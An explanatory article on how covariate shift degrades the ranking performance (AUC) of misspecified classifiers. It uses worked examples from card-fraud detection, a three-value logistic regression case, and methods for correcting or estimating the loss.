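# Why misspecified classifiers rank poorly under covariate shift, and how to correct them

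## Scores, rankings and a change in inputs

A classifier is a rule, learned from labelled examples, for telling one kind of case from another, such as a fraudulent card payment from a genuine one. Most classifiers produce a number for each case, and people often use these numbers only to rank cases and deal with the most worrying first. The ranking can get worse when the classifier is used on a different population from the one that supplied its training examples, even if the relationship between a case's features and its label is exactly the same. This requires both a change in how often different feature values occur and a model too simple to express the true relationship.

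Card fraud shows why the order matters. In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) worked with the payments company Worldline on a stream of 12 million real transactions, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. Investigators check a suspicious transaction by contacting the cardholder, which takes staff time and money, so the system raises a fixed 100 alerts a day.

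The team needs the day's 100 most suspicious transactions, whatever their chances of being fraudulent, so a plain yes or no for each transaction would serve it badly. If the classifier flagged 300 transactions, the team could not tell which 200 to drop. Frauds are so rare that a classifier that labels every transaction genuine is right 99.8% of the time, but it is useless. A transaction with a 5% chance of being fraudulent is 25 times as suspicious as the average one and may well belong among the 100, but a rule that flags only chances above one half would miss it.

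The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Precision top-k metrics*, a chapter of an online textbook, works through one such day on simulated data. The day contained 55 frauds. The classifier, a decision tree only two levels deep, ranked 26 of them in its top 100. A perfect ranking would have put all 55 there, so the team would have missed 29 frauds only because other transactions ranked above them.

### Scores, the ROC curve and the AUC

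The number a classifier gives a case is its *score*. In the Worldline system, the score estimates the probability of fraud given features such as the amount and the terminal. The quantity being estimated is the *true class probability* η(x), which is the probability that a case with input x is positive, meaning that it belongs to the class the user is looking for. η(x) is usually neither 0 nor 1, because two transactions with identical recorded features can turn out differently. The data contain labels but not the value of η(x).

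We can judge an order by counting the positives and negatives that score above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of positives that do, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives that do. The *ROC curve* (for receiver operating characteristic, a name from signal detection) plots the first rate against the second as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The area under it is the *AUC*. It is more useful to think of this area as the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* derives this interpretation in an appendix.

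To compute an AUC by hand, suppose three positives score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three negatives score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. Each of the nine positive-negative pairs counts as 1 if the positive scores higher, 0 if it scores lower and ½ if they tie.

| | negative at 0.7 | negative at 0.4 | negative at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive at 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| positive at 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| positive at 0.4 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

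The total is 6.5 out of 9, so the AUC is about 0.72. A perfect order would get 1, and random scores would average 0.5. The area under the curve is the same. Lowering the threshold past 0.9 moves the curve up by a third, past 0.7 right by a third, past 0.6 up again, past 0.4 diagonally (one positive and one negative at once) and past 0.1 right. The strips underneath have areas of 1/9, 5/18 and 1/3, which add up to 13/18, or about 0.72.

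Squaring every score changes the positives to 0.81, 0.36 and 0.16 and the negatives to 0.49, 0.16 and 0.01, but leaves every cell of the table the same. The same holds for any strictly increasing transformation h, because the table depends only on how the scores compare, and h(a) is greater than h(b) exactly when a is greater than b. A classifier whose scores are all far too high therefore ranks just as well as one whose scores match the observed frequencies, provided the order is the same. A transformation that is non-decreasing but not strictly increasing can change the AUC. Rounding the six scores to the nearest whole number never reverses a pair, but it creates new ties, which lower the AUC to 6 out of 9.

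Zuo (2017), in *Calibration for Stratified Classification Models*, cites two properties of the ROC curve as reasons for judging rankings by it. The curve does not depend on the scale of the scores or on the balance between the classes. Each rate is a share within one class, so doubling the number of genuine transactions without changing their mix of kinds leaves both rates unchanged.

The AUC averages over the whole list, but the fraud team reads only the top. Take three positives (P) and three negatives (N) again. The orders P N P P N N and P P N N P N both place the positive above the negative in 7 of the 9 pairs, but a team with time for two cases finds one positive with the first order and two with the second. The AUC is a good general measure of order, and anyone who can check only a fixed number of alerts should also count the positives among them.

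### When the inputs change

The *source* is the distribution of cases the classifier is trained on, and the *target* is the distribution it is used on. We can correct for a difference between them only if we restrict how they can differ. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of another online textbook, *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes an imaginary world in which every picture stays the same but all the cats are now "dogs" and all the dogs "cats". Unlabelled pictures from that world would look normal, so no one could detect the change from them.

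*Covariate shift* is one such restriction. The distribution of inputs, or covariates, differs between source and target, but the probability of the label given the input, η(x), stays the same. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey gives the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A ban on smoking in public changes how many people smoke heavily, but not the risk of lung cancer for a given habit.

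For example, suppose 10% of a card issuer's transactions in the source are online and 90% are in shops. Fraud accounts for 1% of online transactions and 0.1% of shop transactions. In the target, 40% of transactions are online and 60% are in shops, with the same fraud rates. The *importance weight* w(x) of an input is its target density divided by its source density, so an online transaction has weight 40/10 = 4 and a shop transaction has weight 60/90 = 2/3.

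These weights turn source averages into target averages. Under covariate shift, the target average of any quantity g(x, y) equals the source average of w(x) · g(x, y) (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026, *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*). The fraud rate in the source is 0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 0.1% = 0.19%. Weighting each term gives the fraud rate in the target without using any target labels, 0.10 × 4 × 1% + 0.90 × 2/3 × 0.1% = 0.46%.

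The rule requires *overlap*, which means that every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. Where overlap fails, the weight's denominator is zero, and Dive into Deep Learning states that the weight "should be infinity". No finite weight can correct for this, because the source has no examples of those inputs to reweight.

Fraud teams can cause both covariate shift and a failure of overlap through their choice of which transactions to investigate. One part of the classifier that Carcillo and colleagues describe learns from recent alerts, which investigators have just labeled. Its source data therefore come from the top of earlier rankings, while its target is the whole stream of transactions. If the system selects alerts using only their inputs, the probability of fraud at a given input is the same in the source and the target, so this is covariate shift. But overlap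 fails if some kinds of transaction never reach the top 100, because they never enter that training set. Choosing the alerts at random would restore overlap. Carcillo and colleagues reject that as impractical for any real system and instead test using a few of the daily alerts for exploration.

### Two other kinds of change

The fraud rate in the hypothetical example more than doubled, although no kind of transaction became riskier. So a jump in the share of positives is not enough to identify the kind of shift.

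It could also be *label shift*, where the share of positives changes but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) calls this target shift and defines it alongside covariate shift, in which the distribution of the label given the input stays fixed. For example, more of a doctor's patients have flu in winter, but those who do have much the same symptoms as flu patients in summer.

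Unlike label shift, covariate shift changes the mix of inputs within each class. In the card example, online transactions make up 53% of frauds in the source (0.10 out of 0.19) and 87% in the target (0.40 out of 0.46). Under label shift, that share would have stayed at 53%. Label shift changes η(x), since a cough is more likely to mean flu in January, but it multiplies the odds of being positive by the same factor at every input. The order of the odds therefore stays the same, and a fixed classifier keeps its ROC curve. Covariate shift doesn't change η(x), but it can still make a classifier's ranking worse.

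Third, the label rule itself can change, which Dive into Deep Learning calls concept shift. For example, when psychiatrists revise the criteria for a disorder, a patient may get a diagnosis for symptoms that didn't qualify last year. Old labels are then wrong under the new rule, and if the change is drastic, collecting new ones may be the best option.

A real case can involve more than one kind of shift. The same chapter describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had blood from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it used university students as the healthy group. The chapter calls this extreme covariate shift, but it doesn't fit the definition above, because the probability of the label given the input also changed. Nearly every older man in the startup's data was ill, which is not true of older men in general.

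### Models that cannot fit

A *misspecified model* is a model family in which no member equals the true class probability. Zhang and colleagues define the term correspondingly for linear regression. Their model is correctly specified if some choice of coefficients gives the true average response at almost every input in both the source and the target. Otherwise, even the best coefficients leave a gap, which they call the approximation error.

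The simplest case is a straight line fitted to the curve y = x² by minimizing the average squared error. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is y = x − 1/6. If they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, it is y = 3x − 13/6, which is three times as steep, even though the curve and the fitting method are the same. Fitting a family of functions that includes x² would recover the curve in both cases.

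Collecting more data from the same range does not correct misspecification. Ten noisy points from the first range would give a line somewhere near y = x − 1/6, and another ten would give a slightly different one. A million points would give almost exactly that line, which is still 1/6 too low at x = 0. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* splits the error of ranking rules in the same way, into an estimation error that shrinks with more examples and an approximation error that comes from the family of models and does not shrink.

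Overfitting is nearly the opposite problem. The model family is rich enough, perhaps much too rich for the data, and the fitted model reproduces chance patterns in the training sample. In the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Real-world data*, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, ranks real transactions worse than a single tree two levels deep, and the handbook attributes this to overfitting. A simpler model can reduce overfitting, but it would make misspecification worse.

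Zuo holds that misspecification is almost unavoidable with real data, because a true model needs exactly the right variables in exactly the right functional form. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, argue that very large modern models are flexible enough to make the problem "approximately" well-specified. Both can be right, since Zuo is writing about customer scoring and credit risk, and Ge and colleagues about much larger models. Still, a model can be approximately right where training examples were plentiful and quite wrong where they were scarce, and a shift may move more cases into the region where they were scarce.

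Ge and colleagues prove that for a broad range of well-specified models, ordinary maximum likelihood (choosing the parameters that make the observed labels most probable) on source data alone does as well on the target as any method could, up to a constant factor. These models therefore need no correction for covariate shift. The guarantee does not extend to misspecified models. Zuo concludes that a misspecified model trained on one distribution of inputs can rank cases from another worse than necessary.

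Covariate shift leaves the label rule unchanged. If an online purchase at night was riskier than a shop purchase at noon, it still is, and ranking by η(x), which no score can beat, gives the same order as before. A bad fit does not necessarily spoil a ranking either. Both lines fitted to x² slope upwards, so both put every pair of positive inputs in the right order, however badly they miss the curve. A worse ranking after the shift therefore needs another explanation. The available remedies are to reweight the training examples so that they resemble the target, as Hidetoshi Shimodaira's weighted likelihood did in 2000, to split the cases into strata (non-overlapping groups defined by their inputs) and rank across them, or to recalibrate the finished scores.

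## Why a misspecified model puts cases in the wrong order after a shift

A misspecified model usually puts some pairs of cases in the wrong order. When those pairs are rare in the source, they hardly affect the AUC there, and correcting them would hardly improve the fit. A covariate shift can make the same pairs common. The scores and the risk of each kind of case stay the same, but a much larger share of pairs is now in the wrong order. To measure the resulting loss, we need to know the best possible order.

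### The order that no score can beat

The best way to rank cases is by η(x). At every false positive rate, flagging the cases with the highest η(x) finds at least as many positives as any other rule.

To prove this, suppose a team flags every case whose odds of being positive, η(x)/(1 − η(x)), are at least k, and that this gives a false positive rate of α. Call the flagged cases A. Let B be the cases flagged by any other rule with a false positive rate of at most α. Switching from A to B means dropping the cases that are only in A and adding the cases that are only in B. Every dropped case has odds of at least k, so the team loses at least k positives for each negative it drops. Every added case has odds below k, so the team gains fewer than k positives for each negative it adds. B has no more negatives than A, so the team adds no more negatives than it drops and therefore gains no more positives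 than it loses. With k = 1/4, for example, dropping cases that include 100 negatives loses at least 25 positives, and adding cases that include 100 negatives gains fewer than 25.

This holds for every α, so the ROC curve of η(x) is never below that of another score, and η(x) has the largest possible AUC. The proof needs a threshold that gives a false positive rate of exactly α, and Zuo assumes one exists. If many cases share the same η(x), there may be no such threshold, and the team then has to flag a random part of the tied group. The proof still holds because those cases all have odds of exactly k.

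The input distribution affects which k goes with which α, but not the order, so under covariate shift the best order for the source is also the best order for the target. Zuo proves this for any input distribution on which η(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1. Zuo ranks cases by their odds divided by the overall odds π/(1 − π), where π is the share of positives. A shift can change π, but the order stays the same because every case's odds are divided by the same number.

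The link between the ROC curve and the true model was known before Zuo, who describes it as a new finding. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis proved in 2008, in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, that no score has a higher ROC curve than η(x) at any point. *Combining several screening tests*, a 2002 paper on biomarkers for cancer, had already shown the same for the probability of disease. Both results rely on the Neyman-Pearson lemma of 1933. For a given rate of false alarms, the best test between two hypotheses divides the probability of the data under the second by their probability under the first, and rejects the first if the ratio is high enough. If the hypotheses are "this case is negative" and "this case is positive", this ratio is Zuo's ranking quantity.

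### What a misordered pair costs

Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, show that the scores with the best AUC are exactly those that rank x above x′ whenever η(x) > η(x′). Any other score has a lower AUC, and we can calculate the loss one pair at a time.

If two independently drawn cases have probabilities η = 0.6 and η = 0.3 of being positive, the chance that the first is positive and the second negative is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The chance of the reverse is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. A score that ranks the second case higher is therefore right 12% of the time instead of 42%. The difference, 0.30, equals the difference between the two values of η. This holds for any such pair, because η(x)(1 − η(x′)) − η(x′)(1 − η(x)) = η(x) − η(x′).

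The AUC counts only pairs with different labels, and two independent cases have different labels with probability 2π(1 − π). Dividing by this gives the *ranking regret*, which is the best AUC possible on a distribution minus the AUC the classifier reaches there:

ranking regret = average of m(x, x′) · |η(x) − η(x′)|, divided by 2π(1 − π)

The average is over all independent pairs. The factor m is 1 if the score puts the pair in the wrong order, ½ if the two cases tie, and 0 if the order is right. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* gives the formula for pairs in the wrong order, and the ½ follows from counting ties as half in the AUC.

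For a fixed classifier, covariate shift changes only π and how often each pair occurs, while m and |η(x) − η(x′)| stay the same. A pair becomes w(x) · w(x′) times as common, so two inputs that were both rare can have a very large effect together. For example, if each made up 5% of the source and makes up 45% of the target, each has a weight of 9. Pairs with one of each then go from 0.5% of all pairs to 40.5%, 81 times as many.

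If overlap holds, a score with no regret in the source also has none in the target, because every pair that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. The shift makes the classifier's existing mistakes more common.

### The three-value example

Suppose the input x can only be 0, 1 or 2. Cases with x = 1 are the riskiest, and the shift replaces most x = 0 cases with x = 2 cases.

| x | η(x) | share of source | share of target | fitted probability |
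|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 45% | 10% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 45% | 45% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 45% | 0.64 |

The model is logistic regression, which sets the log odds to a + bx. It is misspecified because η(x) rises and then falls, which a straight line cannot do. The last column shows the fit to an unlimited amount of source data, with a ≈ −0.97 and b ≈ 0.77.

The slope is positive, so the classifier ranks x = 2 first, then 1, then 0. The right order is 1, 2, 0, so the classifier misorders only pairs with one case at x = 1 and one at x = 2.

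These pairs make up 2 × 0.45 × 0.10 = 9% of all pairs in the source, where the share of positives is 0.39. The regret is therefore 0.09 × 0.3 / (2 × 0.39 × 0.61), or about 0.057. In the target, they make up 2 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 40.5% of all pairs, and the share of positives is 0.425. The regret there is 0.405 × 0.3 / (2 × 0.425 × 0.575), or about 0.249.

| | source | target |
|---|---|---|
| misordered pairs | 9% | 40.5% |
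| best possible AUC | 0.708 | 0.670 |
| AUC of the classifier | 0.651 | 0.422 |

In the source, the classifier is a little worse than the best possible ranking. In the target, it is worse than a random one.

The best possible AUC also changes slightly, because it depends on how much η(x) varies from case to case. It equals ½ + A / [4π(1 − π)], where A is the average of |η(x) − η(x′)| over all pairs of cases. A is 0.198 in the source and 0.1665 in the target.

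### Why the fitted slope depends on the inputs

The source distribution also determined which pair the classifier would put in the wrong order. Fitting the same model to the target gives a slope of about −0.32 instead of 0.77, with fitted probabilities of 0.53, 0.45 and 0.37 at x = 0, 1 and 2. If we gradually move cases from x = 0 to x = 2 while keeping x = 1 at 45% of the inputs, the slope reaches zero when x = 2 makes up about 36%.

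The true log-odds rise by 1.79 between x = 0 and x = 1, then fall by 1.25 between x = 1 and x = 2, so no single slope matches both changes. Maximum likelihood minimizes the average loss over the training cases, so more common inputs have more influence on the fitted slope. In the source, nine in ten cases have x = 0 or x = 1, and the fitted slope is positive. The target has few cases at x = 0, so a model fitted to the target has a negative slope. The negative slope also gives the wrong order, because it ranks x = 0 highest when its true odds are the lowest.

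A well-specified model does not have to trade accuracy on some inputs for accuracy on others, as Feng and Tian (2024) show in *Lecture 3*. At any single input, the parameter that gives the true class probability also gives the lowest expected loss. Any other parameter adds to that loss a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is never negative. A parameter that gives the true probability at every input is therefore also best on average, however common each input is.

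*Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) defines a slope, or anything else we estimate by regression, as well-specified if its value does not depend on the distribution of the inputs. By this definition, the slope in the three-value example is misspecified, because it reflects both the label rule and the mix of inputs. No amount of source data will separate the two. Zhang and colleagues accordingly define the optimal coefficients of their linear model as the ones that minimize prediction risk on the target.

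*Models as Approximations I* (2014) points out a problem this causes for meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies: two studies of the same relationship can report different slopes just because their inputs were distributed differently. This is easy to notice with one input, but with several it can be almost impossible to diagnose from the published summaries of each input.

The same paper observes that a model is more likely to look well-specified over a narrow range of inputs, because approximations work better there. If the source in our example contained only x = 0 and x = 1, logistic regression would fit it perfectly, because it has two parameters to fit two values. A check on source data would show no problem, but the model would still rank x = 2 above x = 1.

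### How much misspecification it takes

Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014) distinguish large, small and single-point misspecification in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*. Their example uses straight lines on the interval from −1.5 to 2.5.

When misspecification is large, the true relationship is a cubic curve. No line fits it over the whole interval, but one fits reasonably well between −0.5 and 0.5. If the training inputs cover the whole interval and the test inputs fall mostly in that smaller range, reweighting the training data could improve the predictions a great deal.

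When the misspecification is small, the true function is still a curve, but the best line stays within a small ε of it across the interval. That line's loss is within ε of the best possible loss wherever the test inputs fall in the interval.

Wen and colleagues expect reweighting to help little when misspecification is small or confined to a single point. In the single-point case, the true relationship is a straight line except at one input. Their example is a cancer patient whose tumour disappeared on its own. The line still predicts very well unless the target population consists largely of such patients.

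Bounds on prediction error have to be translated into bounds on ranking error. Suppose every score is within ε of the true probability η(x). The classifier can then misorder two cases only if their true probabilities differ by at most 2ε, so by the regret formula it loses at most ε/(π(1 − π)) of AUC in any target where a fraction π of cases are positive. With 40% positives and ε = 0.01, that is about 0.04. With 0.2% positives, as in the Worldline data, the same ε gives a bound of about 5, which is uninformative because AUC cannot exceed 1. A model whose probabilities are all within one percentage point of the truth may therefore still rank frauds badly.

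The three-value example is close to single-point misspecification, because a line fits x = 0 and x = 1 but not x = 2. The poor fit at x = 2 does little harm in the source, where that value makes up 10% of cases, but the shift raises its share to 45% in the target. Wen and colleagues allow for this exception.

Even when misspecification is small, Wen and colleagues' guarantee may not cover the trained model. The guarantee applies to the line that is close to the truth everywhere, and training may select a different one. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) prove in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* that least squares can choose a much worse model even with unlimited data.

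Amortila and colleagues prove that the squared error caused by misspecification can grow by a factor as large as the largest importance weight, but (up to a constant) no larger. Their construction needs only two candidate models. For example, the first could be too high by 0.1 at every input, so its average squared error is 0.01 on any distribution. The second could be exactly right for 96% of the source and too high by slightly less than 0.5 for the other 4%. Its average squared error in the source is just under 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, so least squares selects it. If the target consists only of that 4%, the importance weight there is 25, and the selected model's squared error is almost 0.25, nearly 25 times the first model's.

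The two models can differ even more in ranking. The first adds the same amount to every prediction, so it ranks cases perfectly. The second raises its predictions for one group by half the scale, so it can rank that group above much riskier cases. This will matter in any target population that includes both this group and others.

This is a worst case, and the errors of straight-line models could not be so sharply concentrated. Amortila and colleagues also give a fitting method that avoids the problem without information about the target. It compares two candidates only on inputs where their predictions differ clearly. Here the two models differ by only 0.1 on the 96%, so the method excludes those inputs and selects the first model because it is better on the rest.

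### When a misspecified model still ranks correctly

Misspecification doesn't harm a ranking if the score is a strictly increasing function of η(x). If there is one input and the probability always rises with it, any line with a positive slope meets this condition. With several inputs, the model also has to get their relative importance right.

Suppose η(x) depends on the inputs only through a weighted sum βx and always rises with it. The model also uses a weighted sum but has the wrong *link function*, the curve that connects the sum to the probability, such as a logistic curve when the true curve flattens much sooner. The classifier still ranks perfectly if its fitted coefficients are a positive multiple of β.

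Li and Duan proved in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (1989) that the fitted coefficients converge to a multiple of β under certain conditions. The loss must be convex, as it is for logistic regression, and its expected value must have a proper minimum. The inputs must also be distributed so that, among cases with the same value of βx, the average of any other weighted sum of the inputs is a linear function of that value. Normal and other elliptically symmetric distributions satisfy this. *Variable Screenings in Binary Response Regressions with Multivariate Normal Predictors* (2014) derives an explicit formula for the multiple when the labels are yes-or-no and the inputs are normal.

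Li and Duan allow a link function of any shape, but the ranking is correct only if the link always rises. The three-value example has only one input, so the model cannot misjudge the relative importance of inputs. The order is still wrong because η(x) rises and falls.

If the condition on the inputs fails, the fitted coefficients can point in the wrong direction. Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, show this for linear regression and bound the error. A shift can therefore move a model from a distribution where its coefficients point in the right direction to one where they don't.

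For example, suppose η depends only on x₁ + x₂ and equals 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 when the sum is 0, 1, 2 and 4, so the logistic link is wrong. In the source, each input (a, b) is as common as (b, a), so logistic regression gives x₁ and x₂ the same coefficient and ranks every input correctly. Then a shift leaves only the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 4), all equally common. Logistic regression fitted to these has coefficients of about 1.57 for x₁ and 0.70 for x₂. It gives (1, 0) a probability of 0.50 and (0, 2) a probability of 0.46. The true values are 0.5 and 0.6, so the model ranks these two inputs in the wrong order.

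In this example, the old classifier would have ranked the new cases perfectly, because it had the right direction and that direction is the same after the shift. Retraining on the target lowers the average loss there but makes the ranking worse.

### What a shift costs when the model can fit

If we add an x² term to the model in the three-value example, the model has three parameters for three values of x, so it can express any η(x). It is then well-specified, and source data alone are enough to learn the right order.

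Ge and colleagues show that ordinary maximum likelihood is the best method in this situation, up to a constant factor. Their result rests on a formula for the method's extra loss on the target, which shrinks in proportion to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where n is the number of source examples. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the source and the target, which measure how precisely data from each distribution determine the parameters.

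The inverse I_S⁻¹ measures how uncertain the parameters remain after training on the source, and I_T measures how much an error in each parameter raises the loss on the target. The trace of their product, written Tr, multiplies each uncertainty by its effect on the loss and adds up the results. A shift greatly raises the target loss if the target depends heavily on parameters that the source leaves uncertain. Without a shift, the two matrices cancel and the trace is the number of parameters.

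For the three-value model with its x² term, the trace is the sum of the importance weights, 0.22 + 1 + 4.5 = 5.72. Without a shift it would be 3, so the shift roughly doubles the number of source examples needed for a given loss on the target. Ge and colleagues give linear regression with d normally distributed inputs as one example. If the spread stays the same, the trace is d plus the squared distance between the source and target means. With 10 inputs and means 10 units apart, the trace rises from 10 to 110, and the model needs 11 times as much data.

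More source data can make up for this, but not for misspecification. With a million source examples, the model with the x² term ranks the target cases almost perfectly, but the straight-line model still has an AUC of about 0.42. Ge and colleagues prove that, for some misspecified models, ordinary maximum likelihood never converges to the best parameter for the target, while a weighted version does.

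### Are large models close enough?

If very large models are "approximately" well-specified, as Ge and colleagues remark, the problem in this section mostly affects small models.

*Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022) reports a simulation with training inputs centred on 0.8 and test inputs centred on 0. Over 200 repetitions, a well-specified cubic model, meaning one that could express the true function, did as well without importance weights as with them. *High-Dimensional Kernel Methods under Covariate Shift* (2024) cites similar findings for some very flexible models, including nearest-neighbour classifiers, when they are well-specified.

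Flexible models can also be misspecified. Kernel ridge regression can fit a very wide range of curves, but Gogolashvili, Zecchin and Kanagawa (2023) show in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that when the true function lies outside that range, the model needs importance weights to reach the best approximation for the target. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) also analyses covariate shift when the true function lies outside the model family, and describes importance weighting as a way to align the source with the target on average.

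*Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) analyses models with more parameters than they need, but it assumes that a linear rule generates the labels in both source and target, so its results don't cover misspecified models.

Ge and colleagues' theorem also applies less well to large models than their remark suggests. It requires the training loss to have a single minimum, although they relax this for one model where two opposite parameters fit equally well. It also requires an invertible Fisher information matrix. Large neural networks generally have neither, since many different parameter settings compute the same function. Ge and colleagues list removing these assumptions as future work. The guarantee also holds only above a minimum sample size, which in their logistic regression example grows with the fourth power of the number of inputs. With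 100 inputs, that would be roughly 100 million examples, though they say this threshold may be higher than necessary.

Training can still choose a poor model for the target when the model family is approximately well-specified. In Amortila and colleagues' two-model example, one candidate was within 0.1 of the truth everywhere, but least squares chose the other, which was off by almost 0.5 where the target had its cases. A large model family probably contains a function close to η(x), but the trained model may not be close to it where source examples are scarce, and none of these papers measures how close large networks come there. Checking a particular classifier requires labelled cases from the region that the shift has made common.

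## Measuring how much of a drop in AUC is bad ranking

A classifier's AUC can fall after a shift even if it ranks cases perfectly by their true probabilities, because the new cases may be harder to tell apart. Suppose the target in the three-value example contained only x = 0 and x = 2, in equal numbers. Their true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.3, so a perfect ranking would have an AUC of 0.567, compared with 0.708 in the source. Recovering that loss would require new information about each case.

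Since ranking regret is the gap below the best possible AUC, a fall in AUC always has two parts:

fall in AUC = fall in the best possible AUC + rise in ranking regret

For the example's original target, the split is as follows (changes calculated before rounding).

| | source | target | change |
|---|---|---|---|
| best possible AUC | 0.708 | 0.670 | −0.038 |
| ranking regret | 0.057 | 0.249 | +0.192 |
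| AUC of the classifier | 0.651 | 0.422 | −0.230 |

The harder mix of cases accounts for 0.038 of the fall, about a sixth. The other 0.192 comes from added ranking regret.

Changes in the two parts can also cancel. If the best possible AUC rises from 0.75 to 0.85 while the regret rises from 0.02 to 0.12, the classifier's AUC stays at 0.73. A team that monitors only the AUC would miss the increase in regret, although a better model could now gain 0.12.

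### What can stand in for the true class probability

With real data, we don't know η(x) or the best possible AUC, so we can only compare the classifier with another model that might be closer to η(x).

One option is to train a flexible reference model, such as a large set of decision trees, on the same source data. No score can have a higher AUC on the target than η(x), so the reference model's target AUC is a lower bound on the best possible AUC. The difference between its AUC and the classifier's is therefore a lower bound on the regret, apart from sampling error. In the three-value example, logistic regression with an x² term is flexible enough for this difference to equal the full regret of 0.249, with an AUC of 0.670 on the target.

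But the reference model may also rank badly where source examples are scarce. The comparison then understates the regret in the target and overstates how much of the drop in AUC comes from harder cases.

Refitting a model on a few labelled target cases avoids this problem, but a small sample can support only a simple model. If we refit the straight-line model to the target in the example, its AUC is 0.578, which is 0.157 higher than the old classifier's. We would conclude that the regret is at least 0.157, when it is actually 0.249. The comparison also needs labelled target cases that were not used for refitting. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, an AUC near 0.67 has a standard error of roughly 0.05, which is larger than the 0.038 that the harder mix contributes here.

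A fall in AUC is hard to explain without such a comparison, as a study of chest X-rays shows. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (Wang, Zhang and Oberst, 2025) estimated each patient's risk of 13 findings before the X-ray was taken, based on notes from earlier hospital stays. The image classifier ranked patients less well within the high-risk group. For edema (fluid in the lungs), its AUC was 0.90 in the quarter of patients with the lowest prior risk and 0.812 in the quarter with the highest.

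They then paired each positive image with a negative one from a patient with nearly the same prior risk. The AUC fell significantly for all 13 findings, including from 0.879 to 0.722 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). In a milder version, they kept all the images but weighted them to make the label independent of prior risk. The AUC again fell for every finding, but significantly for only six.

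Wang and colleagues offer two explanations that they cannot separate. The classifier may rely on traces of the patient's history in the image, which no longer help once prior risk is balanced, or negative images from high-risk patients may look more like positive ones. If a second model were trained on the matched images and also reached only about 0.72 for pneumothorax, the second explanation would be more likely.

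The X-ray experiment is not a pure covariate shift, because its weights depend on the label as well as the prior risk. The weights can therefore change the probability of disease given the image, and so change the best ranking of the images.

### Estimating the target AUC without target labels

Under covariate shift, labelled source cases are enough to estimate an AUC on the target. We take every pair of one source positive i and one source negative j, and weight it by how much more common the shift makes it:

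estimated target AUC = Σ w(xᵢ) · w(xⱼ) · c(i, j) / Σ w(xᵢ) · w(xⱼ)

Here c(i, j) is 1, ½ or 0, as in the ordinary AUC, and both sums run over all the positive-negative pairs.

Suppose we have 1,000 held-out source cases from the three-value example. Their weights are 0.22 for x = 0, 1 for x = 1 and 4.5 for x = 2.

| x | positives | negatives | weighted positives | weighted negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
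| 0 | 90 | 360 | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 270 | 180 | 270 | 180 |
| 2 | 30 | 70 | 135 | 315 |

The classifier ranks x = 2 highest, then x = 1, then x = 0, so the weighted positives at x = 2 score above 260 weighted negatives and tie with 315. Counting each tie as half, they contribute 135 × (260 + 157.5) = 56,362.5. The positives at x = 1 contribute 270 × (80 + 90) = 45,900, and those at x = 0 contribute 20 × 40 = 800. The total is 103,062.5 out of 425 × 575 = 244,375 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.422, equal to the true target AUC. The same calculation gives a reference model's target AUC, so we can also estimate the split without target labels.

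The estimate assumes covariate shift, overlap and accurate weights, and it requires both positives and negatives in the source sample. It can also be noisy. Only 30 positives have x = 2, but they count as 135 after weighting, so a few more or fewer by chance would noticeably change the result.

*An Estimand-Focused Approach for AUC Estimation, Generalization, and Comparison* (Liu, Mao and Wang, 2025) applies this formula to biomarkers, measurements that doctors use to predict an outcome. This requires the additional assumption that patients with the same recorded characteristics and outcome have the same distribution of biomarker values in both populations. A classifier that computes its score from x alone always meets this condition.

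In the simulations, the true target AUC was 0.81 and each source sample had 800 patients. Under a severe shift, the unweighted AUC was wrong by only 2.9% on average, or about 0.023. That error was enough to make its 95% confidence intervals contain the true value only 60% of the time. Weighting the source sample to match the target's averages raised that share to about 95%.

Under the same severe shift, the typical error was 0.027 both with weights from a wrong model of how patients entered the sample and with no weights, compared with 0.017 when the sampling model was right. Matching did well under favourable conditions, because the averages that Liu and colleagues matched included the squared characteristics that drove most of the sampling in their simulation.

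Liu and colleagues also tested how well stair-climbing power predicts whether lung cancer patients survive beyond six months. Among 116 American participants in two drug trials, the unweighted AUC was 0.66. To estimate the AUC for trial-eligible patients across the United States, they used the characteristics of 7,119 patients from earlier trials. Six adjustment methods gave estimates between 0.75 and 0.79, with standard errors from 0.09 to 0.17. With errors that large, the apparent rise of about 0.11 could easily be due to chance.

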